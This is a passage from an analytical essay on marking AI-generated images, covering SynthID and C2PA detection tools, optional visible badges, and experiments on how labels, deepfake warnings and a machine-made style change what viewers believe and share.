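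OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May and to its audio in July. Apple followed with iOS 27.2, which marks pictures from Image Playground and real photographs edited with AI tools such as Clean Up and Expand, according to Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026). Photorealistic pictures arrived with iOS 27 in September, so they seem to have reached users some weeks before the mark did. Google made its visible badge optional in August but kept both hidden marks, according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026).

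Apple's choice to mark edited photographs is defensible because Expand generates scenery that was never there. But it will probably put the mark on many more real photographs, which makes a positive result harder to interpret.

Until October 2026, only selected journalists, researchers and other testers could use Google's standalone detector. Now anyone who signs in can. According to Rijo, the site accepts 20 file formats and returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. At launch it could read marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple would follow, and Ubergizmo's November test found the mark in a picture from an iPhone.

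| Tool | Who can use it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone who signs in, up to a daily limit | SynthID marks from Google and its partners |
| OpenAI's public checker | Anyone | OpenAI's own marks in images, audio and PDFs |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved research and academic institutions | textGrain marks |
| A C2PA reader, such as Google's Credentio | Anyone, on their own computer | Intact C2PA records from any company |

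Google forbids automated bulk checks with its watermark detector and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. These limits are inconvenient for a newsroom with thousands of pictures to sort, but they have a security purpose, because someone trying to remove a watermark benefits from being able to test whether they have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues name limits on detector use as one defence, and warn that watermarks become particularly easy to remove if the attacker has the detection model itself. Google can therefore offer the detector as a website more safely than it can give the software away.

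Signed records don't have this problem, because the public key that checks a signature can't forge one. In August 2026, Google released its C2PA code for anyone to use. According to *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026), the same code runs in nearly 40 Google products, and developers can use it to check files without sending them to any company. A journalist could check a confidential picture this way, but only if the picture still had its record, and pictures shared on social media often lose theirs.

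OpenAI takes a middle position. Its checker for images and audio is public, and newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits, but businesses that want to detect commercial fraud currently can't. Only institutions that study the subject can use its text detector, so the landlord couldn't check the tenant's letter, even if the tenant lived in the EU and the letter was long enough to carry a mark. It is debatable whether that is a loss, because the letter was honest and the mark would show only that ChatGPT had been involved.

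According to TechPlugged's *Google Adds AI-Image Detection to Gemini App Through SynthID Watermarking*, Google's Gemini app confirms when a picture carries Google's mark, but if it finds none, it guesses from how the picture looks. This guess is a very different kind of evidence from a detected mark. AI models can be badly wrong when they judge pictures by appearance, as Claude Fable 5 was with real portraits in the comparison described earlier. In a chat reply, though, the two results may look much the same to a user.

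### Checking the flooded hospital

Someone who sees the cropped screenshot of the flooded hospital in a feed and has no detector learns nothing from the watermark or the signed file record, unless the platform reads watermarks and adds a label. Even then, they may not know how the platform identified the image as AI-generated.

If the person uploads the screenshot to Google's detector, and the generator belonged to one of the participating companies, the result will probably be "Watermark detected", since the mark survives most ordinary handling. That is good evidence that an AI tool generated or edited the picture, and a newspaper editor should stop treating it as a plain photograph. It doesn't show whether the whole scene is invented, because a real photograph of the flood edited with Clean Up would get the same result.

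"Watermark not detected" would settle little, since the generator might not use SynthID or rough handling might have destroyed the mark.

A C2PA reader will find no record in the screenshot, or in most ordinary photographs. The person would have to trace the picture back to the earliest post, as Full Fact did with the real one, and hope the platform had kept the record. An intact record could show that the picture was AI-generated and which tool made it, which is far more than a watermark reveals.

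The record could also include the date. If the picture was older than the storm, the date would show that the caption was wrong, whether or not a machine had made the picture. A trustworthy date would have helped with most of the old clips that people passed off as Hurricane Melissa. If the company also keeps its records online and the watermark leads back to them, the person could recover the date from the screenshot alone.

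## Visible badges and labels

A badge or label is a compromise between a drawn style and a hidden mark. Anyone can read it without software, and the picture behind it can stay realistic. The furniture firm can show a convincing sofa and put a small logo in the corner. Most large platforms use some form of badge or label. But people may not notice the label, and even those who read and believe it may keep the impression the picture gave them.

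### Google's optional badge

Google's Gemini app used to put a visible badge on the pictures, videos and songs it made. On 14 August 2026, Google added a "Media watermark" setting that lets users turn the badge off. According to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026), Josh Woodward, the vice-president who leads Gemini, had asked users for their biggest complaints, and removing the badge was one of the ten most popular requests. Thurrott (2026) reports that Woodward announced the change with the words "Papercut fixed", using software slang for a small annoyance.

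Users cannot turn off the SynthID watermark or the C2PA record, and the badge stays in countries whose laws require one. People can still ask Gemini or Google Search about a picture, but they would only think to do so if they already suspected it.

The badge is still on by default, but users can now turn it off. This gives a determined forger very little, since anyone could already crop the badge out. The change probably matters more for people who mean no harm. Cropping requires a decision for each picture, but someone who turns the badge off to make a birthday invitation may still have it off months later, when they make a realistic picture of a storm.

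### Whether people notice the sign

For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in the United States over Zoom, 15 of them sighted and 13 blind or with low vision. They shared their screens while they looked at AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Each post disclosed the use of AI in several places. The table shows how many people used each sign before the interviewer pointed it out.

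| Where the sign was | Sighted (of 15) | Blind or low vision (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 4 | 5 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 4 |
| Description | 8 | 3 |
| Other users' comments | 6 | 1 |
| Badge on the picture or video | 8 | 0 |
| One-line platform label | 5 | 0 |
| Platform notice behind a "more" button | 1 | 1 |
| Platform label that alternates with the location | 1 | 0 |

The signs that platforms had designed to identify AI content did worst. YouTube's notice was inside the description, which only one person in each group opened. Instagram's label alternated with the place name in the same spot, so a person who saw "New York" had no reason to look again. The count for that label means little, though, because it appeared only in the mobile app and most participants used laptops. Badges did better with sighted people, but some missed them because the text was small and faint.

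None of the blind participants noticed a badge, and their screen readers (software that reads a page aloud) did not read captions built into a video. Finding a label elsewhere on the page is also hard while a video plays, because its audio overlaps with the screen reader's. Some participants wanted a spoken notice, or a disclaimer before the video starts. Instagram's description of one AI-generated picture included a model standing against a black pillar in a subway station, but not the fact that AI had made the picture. Ide and colleagues also cite earlier research in which misinformation warnings on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users.

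A drawn style would not help blind people much either. An automatic description might mention that a picture is a cartoon, but participants had reason to distrust these descriptions. Facebook had automatically described one participant's photo of a puppy as a child and a cat.

Twenty-eight people are too few for precise rates, and they knew the interview was about AI, so casual viewers would probably notice less. Often there is no label to notice. The audit that found labels on 61% of marked uploads also looked at deepfakes that experts had identified in contexts where they could harm society, and *Unspectacular Feed* reports that only 33% of those carried a platform label.

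### What a label does to belief

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some people saw the post with a label and others saw it without one. Everyone then did an unrelated task to take their attention off the post, and rated how much they believed its main claim.

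Every label reduced belief, but by different amounts. The table gives the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Generated with AI | 1 | −0.14 |
| Checked by independent fact-checkers ("False") | 1 | −0.23 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 1 | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | 2 | −0.28 |
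| Generated with AI, and could mislead people | 2 | −0.34 |

These effects are small. If belief followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 to about its 37th. In the second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues varied the statement about AI and the warning about misleading people separately. Each reduced belief by itself, and neither strengthened the other's effect.

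The wording of a label affects what people take it to mean. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises earlier research by Epstein and others in which participants correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A platform that wants to stop a false picture has reason to use the harsher words. Those words would be unfair on a furniture catalogue, so a platform that labels everything automatically more or less has to use the mild wording, which does the least to change what people believe.

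Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading pictures, so we can't tell from their results how a label affects a true claim. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that AI had done the whole job without a person, not that the headline was false.

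The same problem arises with pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI pictures, but also made participants more sceptical of true claims illustrated with them. Hurricane Melissa did damage Black River Hospital, so a label on the fake picture could stop people from believing the picture is real but also make them doubt that the hospital was damaged. It could also affect how people judge the unlabelled posts around it.

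Other results are mixed. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images. Labels reduced how much human involvement people saw in a picture, even when it was not AI-generated, but did not affect whether people thought it was true. The Debrief describes an experiment with science posts in which an AI label raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered that of correct information. The results may differ because people have different reasons to doubt a fabricated news picture and a written health claim. It seems safe to conclude that labels can change what people believe about a picture's origin, but their effect on belief in the claim is usually small and may not go in the intended direction.

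### Sharing and persuasion

Labels do even less to stop people sharing. In Wittenberg and colleagues' two experiments, labels reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations and had no clear effect on commenting. The plain "AI-generated" wording tended to make little difference. People share pictures because they find them funny or alarming, as well as because they believe them, and a label doesn't make a picture less funny. The experiments measured intentions in a survey, and people may behave differently in a real feed.

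Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *From AI labels to trust*, tested a badge inside the video frame instead of a notice beside the post. Their 617 participants watched a video of about five and a half minutes, made with OpenAI's Sora, on a method of working in timed intervals. For half of them, the words "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" stayed in the upper-left corner throughout, covering about 5% of the picture. The badge made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on willingness to use or share the advice. That response is reasonable, because the advice works equally well whoever made the video.

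Labeling an argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive, because a reader can judge the reasons without knowing who wrote them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, with a margin of error of about two points in either direction. Even a two-point reduction would be only about a fifth of the messages' average effect.

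About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet they rated the message as no less accurate than other participants did. Altay and Gilardi's participants rated labeled headlines as less accurate, but they saw only the headline and had no argument to judge.

Some of the study's design choices favour this result. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies, corrected the factual errors by hand, and called the AI an "expert", which is more flattering than most labels online. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which the label "AI-written" did make health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. It also describes an experiment with 554 participants in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, more so when people thought they were talking to a human.

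### A fake confession after a warning

A video of a confession is a harder test, because its value as evidence depends on whether the person really spoke. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. Some of those who saw the deepfake first read a warning that the platform had identified this video as a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

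Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment added a real version of the video, with an actor, and a general warning that deepfakes exist.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29, so the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, much more than the labels on pictures achieved. In the first experiment, 52 people who had read the warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still gave it as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. The third experiment used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Of the 30 people in it who had read the warning and accepted that the video was fake,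 15 relied on it anyway.

Many people also believed the researchers when they falsely warned that the real video was a deepfake, which would help a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. Whether the video was real or fake, the general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt without making them any more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

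The main objection is that Carter is fictional. Some participants may have meant only that Carter was guilty in the story, as a cinema audience might say of a film character. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The second experiment's groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. A larger study addresses the sample size, but not the use of a fictional person.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who blamed a local politician, Christian Whittaker. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was likely to be false. It reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, accounting for roughly 13%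 of the variation in scores in the first and 6% in the second. Warned participants still believed more strongly in his guilt than participants who had not seen the video.

In the second experiment, a voice at the start introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the damaging introduction removed only about half of the video's effect. Real labels would probably reduce the effect less, because these participants had to look at the warning by itself for at least five seconds.

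### Why the impression stays

Spearing and colleagues attribute the result to people's need for a complete story. Somebody drove into the victim and left, and a viewer who discards the witness's account no longer knows who. That gap is uncomfortable, so the viewer keeps using the only name available. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits earlier research on corrections to false news. It also suggests that labels would work better if they supplied the missing fact, as in "This video is fake, and police have charged someone else."

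People may also remember a claim but forget that it was labelled as AI-generated. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether 101 people spontaneously sorted content by whether a human or an AI had written it, and found that they remembered poorly which of the two it was. This was an initial study of written content, so it is only suggestive for pictures.

People also rely more on what they see in a video than on the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants who thought the warned video was fake to explain why. Depending on the experiment, 20% to 43% mentioned the warning, while 62% to 80% mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. This is worrying for the future of labels because the defects are disappearing, and a warning on a flawless fake would have to persuade people without them.

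### What disclosure costs the honest

A label can also lower trust in the person who uses it. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a set of 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, whether voluntarily or because they had to. It also cites a study of news sites in which readers said they preferred detailed disclosures, but those disclosures reduced their trust and their subscriptions, even though they led readers to check sources more.

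This gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. One creator who used AI to adapt magazine pictures to fit a layout had not disclosed it, fearing that people would assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. In the economic model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), compulsory disclosure also makes creators as a group worse off, even when it benefits the platform.

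The system in *Unspectacular Feed* tries to make disclosure worthwhile by replacing the short label with something closer to film credits. Creators record which AI technique they used, why, and which part of the picture it changed, and viewers can open this record. The researchers tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures of the conflict between the United States and Iran.

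The creators' records were often inconsistent, even though they were trying to be honest and had the facts in front of them. For the same fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation" as the technique and six chose something else, including one who chose "audio cleanup" for a still image. For another picture, three attached a link to an AI conversation, and all three links belonged to the wrong task. A detailed label's accuracy depends on the person who fills it in, so a platform would need some way to check it.

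Viewers sensibly gave the fully generated example the lowest average credibility, 1.53 out of 5, compared with 2.33 for the partly generated one and 4.27 for the real one. They could appreciate a disclosure and still doubt the picture. One said, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less", even when the publisher had volunteered the information. The pictures also differed in content, which may have affected the ratings. A checklist had prompted the viewers to open the credits, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do in an ordinary feed. Most would probably not open them, judging by how few of Ide and colleagues' participants opened YouTube's notice.

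The system also has a mode that blurs the AI-made parts of a picture and prints the creator's explanation over them. Anyone who shares the post shares the blurred version unless they choose otherwise. Like the halo in *Welcome to Chechnya*, the sign is on the synthetic part and stays with it.

### A badge compared with a drawn style

A corner badge usually covers a small area at the edge of a picture. Fu and colleagues' badge took up about 5% of the frame, and trimming the top and left edges would have removed it along with very little of the scene, leaving an unmarked realistic picture. A drawn style is in every part of the picture, so any crop of the drawn hospital is still a drawing.

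A badge can be made harder to remove. A creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* suggested covering a war picture with a large, faint watermark, as photo agencies do with previews. Nobody could crop that out, though an AI editing tool might erase it. But it would also spoil the picture for honest users, who already disliked Google's small logo enough to ask for its removal. Making a badge harder to remove therefore brings its drawbacks closer to those of a machine-made style.

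Badges and labels leave the picture intact, which is sometimes what people need. If a photographer takes a real picture of a flooded hospital and uses AI to remove a passer-by, most of the picture is still evidence of the flood. A badge or label can disclose the edit and preserve that evidence, whereas turning the photograph into a cartoon would destroy it. If the picture is wholly generated, there is no evidence to preserve, and the realism that a badge leaves in place can only make people believe in a scene that never existed.

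Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that this matters even when nobody crops out the label, since people who believed the warning still drew on what they had seen. A drawing wouldn't look like a recording, but it might still make the accusation, as a cartoon of Carter pocketing a bribe would. Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Wittenberg and colleagues tested a drawn version of the same scene, so their results can't show how much of the remaining effect comes from realism and how much from the story.

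Unlike a style, a label can state a fact. AlgoSoc, a research programme, considers a generic "AI-generated" label too uninformative and wants labels to show how much AI was involved and give some context. A platform could write beside the fake hospital picture that AI generated the image but that the storm did damage the real Black River Hospital. That would correct viewers' belief about the picture without weakening their true belief that the hospital was damaged, and it would fill the gap that Spearing and colleagues describe. But someone at the platform would have to know the facts and write the label for each picture, and the label would be lost in a cropped screenshot.

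## How viewers respond to realistic, drawn and suspect-looking images

If fake pictures mislead people mainly because they look real, a drawn picture, such as a cartoon of the flooded hospital, will mislead far fewer people than a photorealistic one, but if the story matters more, it may mislead nearly as many. A company considering a machine-made look also has to ask how the look will disadvantage its users, because people react badly to pictures that they merely suspect of being AI-generated.

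### Separating realism from the story

A researcher could test this by showing people a false claim, such as that a storm had destroyed a hospital, and randomly assigning them to see it with a photorealistic picture, with a drawing of the same scene, or with no picture. Everyone would later rate how much they believed the claim. The difference between the photorealistic and drawing groups would show what realism adds, and the difference between the drawing and text-only groups would show what any illustration adds. Even a drawing may well increase belief. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, draw on psychological research in which pictures made news headlines seem more accurate and photographs made claims seem truer even when they provided no evidence. A drawing might have a similar effect, since it also helps people imagine the scene.

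The main studies of realism test only pictures and videos that imitate the real thing. The closest experiment to a comparison with drawn images comes from research on virtual humans. *Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism* (2025) compares photorealistic and semi-realistic versions of an animated character, and varies how lifelike its movements are, in neutral, happy, angry and sad scenes. It measures how strongly viewers feel the character's presence, how much affinity they feel for it and how intense the emotions seem, but not whether they believe a claim. The evidence that drawn pictures mislead people less is therefore indirect.

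### What a realistic look adds to a false claim

For *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (2024), Peng, Qian and colleagues closely examined 4,335 pictures from about 100 Instagram and Twitter accounts that often posted AI images between July 2022 and August 2023. About 84% were photorealistic. Of those, fewer than 9% had a visible error such as a twisted limb, and at most 1.5% carried a mark that identified them as AI-generated.

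Yet about 60% of the photorealistic pictures showed things that don't belong together, such as Pope Francis on a skateboard. Peng and colleagues build on a distinction between how a picture is rendered and whether its scene could plausibly happen. A picture can look exactly like a photograph, and viewers can still infer from its subject that no camera recorded it. An absurd subject can therefore serve as disclosure without making the picture look less realistic, but this depends on viewers agreeing about what is absurd. The 2023 picture of the Pope in a designer puffer jacket, for example, deceived many Twitter users. This kind of disclosure also can't help with pictures of disasters, since a flooded hospital after a hurricane is plausible.

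Peng and colleagues found the pictures mostly through accounts that were open about using AI, so the figures are weak evidence of what deceivers post. They also counted features of the pictures without asking viewers how they reacted.

Ye and colleagues wrote 1,000 false claims about the real world and requested each one in ten formats, including a documentary photograph, a newspaper page, a phone alert, an official document and a chat conversation. Four commercial generators made about 40,000 pictures. Twenty people then each rated 100 pictures, from a sample of 1,000, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how convincingly they resembled real evidence. Pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored highly in all ten formats. Seven AI models rated them by the same criteria and gave an average of about 4.1 when the request was simple.

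Twenty people rated the 1,000 pictures, and each picture received only about two human ratings. Raters judged how convincing a picture looked, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on belief. All ten formats were realistic, so we can't tell from the ratings how a drawing would have scored.

The formats did differ in how easily a generator could produce the false evidence. The table gives the share of requests that produced a picture with the top score for conveying the claim, as judged by another AI model.

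| Generator | Documentary photograph | Social media post | All ten formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 23.9% | 93.9% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 17.5% | 68.4% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 74.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 23.0% | 91.9% | 73.2% |

Ye and colleagues take the low scores for photographs as a sign of stronger safeguards. Another possible explanation is that photographs contain few words. A picture of a polling station can't show that officials cancelled an election, whereas a fake news alert can say so. The documentary photographs from OpenAI's generator still averaged 3.99 out of 5 for conveying the claim, which fits pictures that show a relevant scene but can't state the whole claim.

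Proposals that concentrate on photorealism would miss some false evidence. A fake phone alert saying that a hospital has closed is mostly text on a plain background, and nobody would take it for a camera recording. A generator that refused to make photographs could still make it, and the classifier described earlier, which estimates how photographic a picture looks, would probably let it through. To prevent false evidence, a style rule would also have to cover imitations of documents and screens. It is much less obvious what a drawn version of those would be, though wobbly handwriting might work for an alert.

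A worn or second-hand look can also make a fake more believable. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could recognise AI-generated visual misinformation after it was altered to imitate the way pictures circulate. Recognition fell by 6.5 percentage points when a picture looked like a phone photo of another picture, by 10.3 points when it looked cropped and by 11.1 points when it looked like a screen capture. Ordinary loss of quality made almost no difference, and making the fakes look faxed raised recognition by 9.4 points. The researchers explain that blur, odd angles and missing edges give the viewer an innocent reason for defects. People may respond differently from AI models, but the explanation would apply to them too. If people respond the same way, the cropped screenshot of the flooded hospital may have been more convincing than the original post, even apart from its missing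 caption.

Synthetic footage can also make a message less credible. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports an experiment with four versions of a video. Viewers rated the message's credibility at 6.18 on average for the baseline version and 5.64 for the version with software-made pictures and narration, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen viewer of the baseline version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the fully synthetic version about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The loss is larger than the effect of most labels on belief, although the two experiments measured different things. It may come from viewers noticing something artificial, in which case it should shrink as generators improve.

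### What audiences say they would accept

People who talk about AI pictures in the news distinguish between illustration and evidence. For *Reality Re-Imag(in)ed* (2025), Strikovic and Cools held four focus groups in Amsterdam in October 2024 with 25 people of varied ages and education. Participants worried most that people take pictures as proof that what they show is real. One man said that a photograph might have a misleading story around it but the image itself is real, while AI could show two politicians sitting together who had never met. Participants also thought that people absorb a picture while scrolling past it, and that they would not know how to check one.

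When the moderators asked about possible benefits, participants accepted graphs and other pictures that guide the reader. One was happy with AI pictures if they were "just cartoons or imitations", and another immediately added that they should not be used for war. Participants cared about both how a picture looked and what it was used for in the story.

Strikovic and Cools showed their participants no pictures, so these opinions are about kinds of images in general. Someone who approves of cartoons in principle might still object to a particular one. The objection about war could apply to drawings as much as to photographs, since a cartoon airstrike can trivialise real deaths, but it is unclear from the discussion whether participants meant it that way.

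RMIT University in Melbourne led a larger project on the same subject, drawing on three years of interviews and focus groups in Australia and six other countries (ADM+S Centre, *Generative AI is already being used in journalism*, 2025). MediaPost's *The AI Comfort Zone* gives some of the project's figures and reports that people's comfort depends partly on how far journalists use photorealistic AI pictures and video to represent real life.

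| What journalists would use AI to make | Comfortable | Comfortable, including with conditions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D models | 70.3% | 90.7% | The models are accurate |
| Background footage | 28.3% | 60.3% | Disclosure, generic content, no people shown |
| A virtual news presenter | 6.45% | 9.6% | Disclosure |

Background footage, which journalists call b-roll, runs while a reporter talks. The share of participants comfortable with AI-generated b-roll rose from 28.3% to 60.3% when conditions were attached, but disclosure was only one of them. The other two were that the footage shows something generic and that it shows no people. MediaPost's summary doesn't make clear whether a person had to want all three. Another 39.6% were uncomfortable because of possible job losses or inaccuracy. Since that group and the 60.3% add up to almost everyone, the 60.3% must include those who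 were comfortable from the start, so about 32% of participants changed their answer when the conditions applied.

Disclosure was the only condition for the presenter, and it added only about three points. If disclosure were all that mattered, it should have reassured more people. Footage of a generic street without people doesn't purport to show a particular event, whereas a presenter appears to be a person telling you the news. RMIT University's *AI-generated journalism falls short of audiences' expectations* also reports that most participants were comfortable with AI icons for an infographic. Icons are drawn, small and unlikely to mislead anyone, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities made people comfortable.

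Participants also more readily accepted AI that blurs part of a picture because they were familiar with the effect from video calls. Attitudes to AI pictures could therefore soften as more people make them, and answers from a few years ago may already be stricter than current views. The percentages come from interviews and focus groups, so they are less precise than their decimal places imply.

None of these answers measures how a picture affects people. A viewer can be comfortable with a cartoon and still come to believe a false claim it illustrates.

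### The penalty for looking machine-made

People who use AI generators have a practical reason to avoid a machine-made look, because viewers who notice it trust them less. The research firm Nielsen Norman Group compared AI-generated pictures with real stock photographs at the top of web pages and asked people whether they trusted the company behind the page. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), itself an AI-generated summary, trust did not differ between the two until a viewer suspected AI. Suspicion lowered trust even when the photograph was real. One participant dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated", although the question was only about the company.

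Viewers in this test seem to have become suspicious on their own, so the cause is uncertain. Someone who already disliked a page might have looked harder for faults in its picture. But shoppers describe a similar reaction. *AI-Generated Product Photos Are Putting Off Online Shoppers, Study Finds* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a survey by Baymard, a firm that researches online shopping, in which most American shoppers said they felt less confident about buying a product if its photos looked AI-generated. This is reasonable, because they rely on photos to judge the texture, size and colour of a sofa they can't touch. Even an honest drawing of the sofa would help them less.

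AI-generated pictures can do better than real ones if viewers don't suspect them. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults saw professional-looking headshots, some of them photographs and some AI-generated pictures of the same people. They rated the AI-generated headshots higher in quality, but perceived quality fell when the researchers disclosed that a picture was AI-generated. A job applicant who wants a good portrait therefore does best with a realistic AI picture and no disclosure. A generator that gave the portrait a recognisable style would remove that advantage.

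Images of some subjects attract suspicion whether or not AI made them. De Winter and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes as they viewed AI-generated pictures of designs. People looked first at the AI picture more often when it showed a futuristic design than when it showed a standard one. The researchers think people treat a futuristic look as a sign that an image is artificial, and so may reject real but unusual designs as fake while accepting conventional-looking fakes.

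The penalty therefore often falls on the wrong people. Human annotators in *SynCred-Bench* recognised 60.2% of the AI-generated misinformation but also wrongly flagged 35.8% of the other images. Taking the majority verdict on each image still left 27.0% wrongly flagged. Das found that American adults recognised pictures from recent generators only 54% of the time, so suspicion is a poor way to decide which pictures deserve less trust. It is also tiring, and Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, describes research on the limits and burdens of leaving individuals to deal with fakes through constant scepticism.

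If people could recognise a machine-made style with certainty, the penalty would at least fall on pictures that are actually AI-generated. But users of compliant generators would then face it for every picture, even harmless ones, whereas now they face it only when someone notices. The size of the penalty also varies. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* concludes that reactions to disclosed AI use depend on the audience, the context, and the kind and amount of AI involved.

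### Liking a picture and believing that a person made it

People also tend to credit the pictures they like to humans. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. Readers saw 50 artworks, 24 by people and 26 AI-generated, in styles ranging from Renaissance painting to digital art. More than 11,000 readers said which ones a human had made, and most then named a favourite.

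The test shows that a drawn or painted style reveals little about whether a person or AI made a picture. Readers mistook 42% of the AI-generated pictures for human work and 37% of the human pictures for AI work. The organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so the test was harder than everyday viewing, and the readers were probably more interested in AI than most people.

People were more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged its origin, 76.6% thought it was human-made, compared with 54.6% of other respondents judging the same pictures. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It appeared for all 50 pictures. For example, only 9% of other respondents thought the AI-generated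 *Ancient Gate* was human-made, compared with 22% of those who liked it best. The effect was about the same size for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so people were not simply recognising famous paintings.

People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Chen and colleagues find some support for each explanation. The link between enjoyment and belief was strongest among readers who disliked AI art, at 24.8 points, as you'd expect if belief affects enjoyment. But it was still 16.6 points among those who thought most highly of AI art, who have less reason to enjoy a picture less because AI made it. Because nobody controlled what readers liked or believed, the study can't separate the two explanations, and both may be happening.

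An older experiment with poems, reanalysed by Chen and colleagues, gives a rough estimate of how much disclosing AI authorship lowers ratings. Some participants read ten poems with a poet's name attached, and others read the same poems with a note that an AI program had written them. The first group rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale. The comparison mixes human authorship with the prestige of a known poet, so disclosure probably lowers ratings less when the alternative is an unknown illustrator.

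These findings bear on how obvious a machine-made style has to be, because viewers can most easily miss or explain away a faint sign in a picture they love, and those are the pictures people are likely to share. Many readers in the test said they looked for small errors such as malformed hands, but they were no less likely to credit their favourites to a human. Polish counted against a picture. When readers explained a verdict with phrases like "too perfect" or "too smooth", the verdict was "AI" 72% of the time.

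Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it. With a recognisable style, they would have known it was AI-generated. They would have enjoyed the picture less but credited the right source, so it is debatable whether they would have lost anything by knowing.

### When everyone can see that a picture is synthetic

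People often respond strongly to things they know are made up, as cinema audiences do. Knowing that a picture is synthetic may therefore not protect viewers, though the case for a machine-made style assumes it would.

In the art test, about 23% of the people who named a favourite picture believed it was AI-generated. Roughly one respondent in six had chosen an AI-generated picture and correctly identified it as such. Among those with the highest opinion of AI art, 36% believed a machine had made their favourite. Liking a painting is very different from changing one's mind about a political question, but these results show that people can like a picture even when they believe a machine made it.

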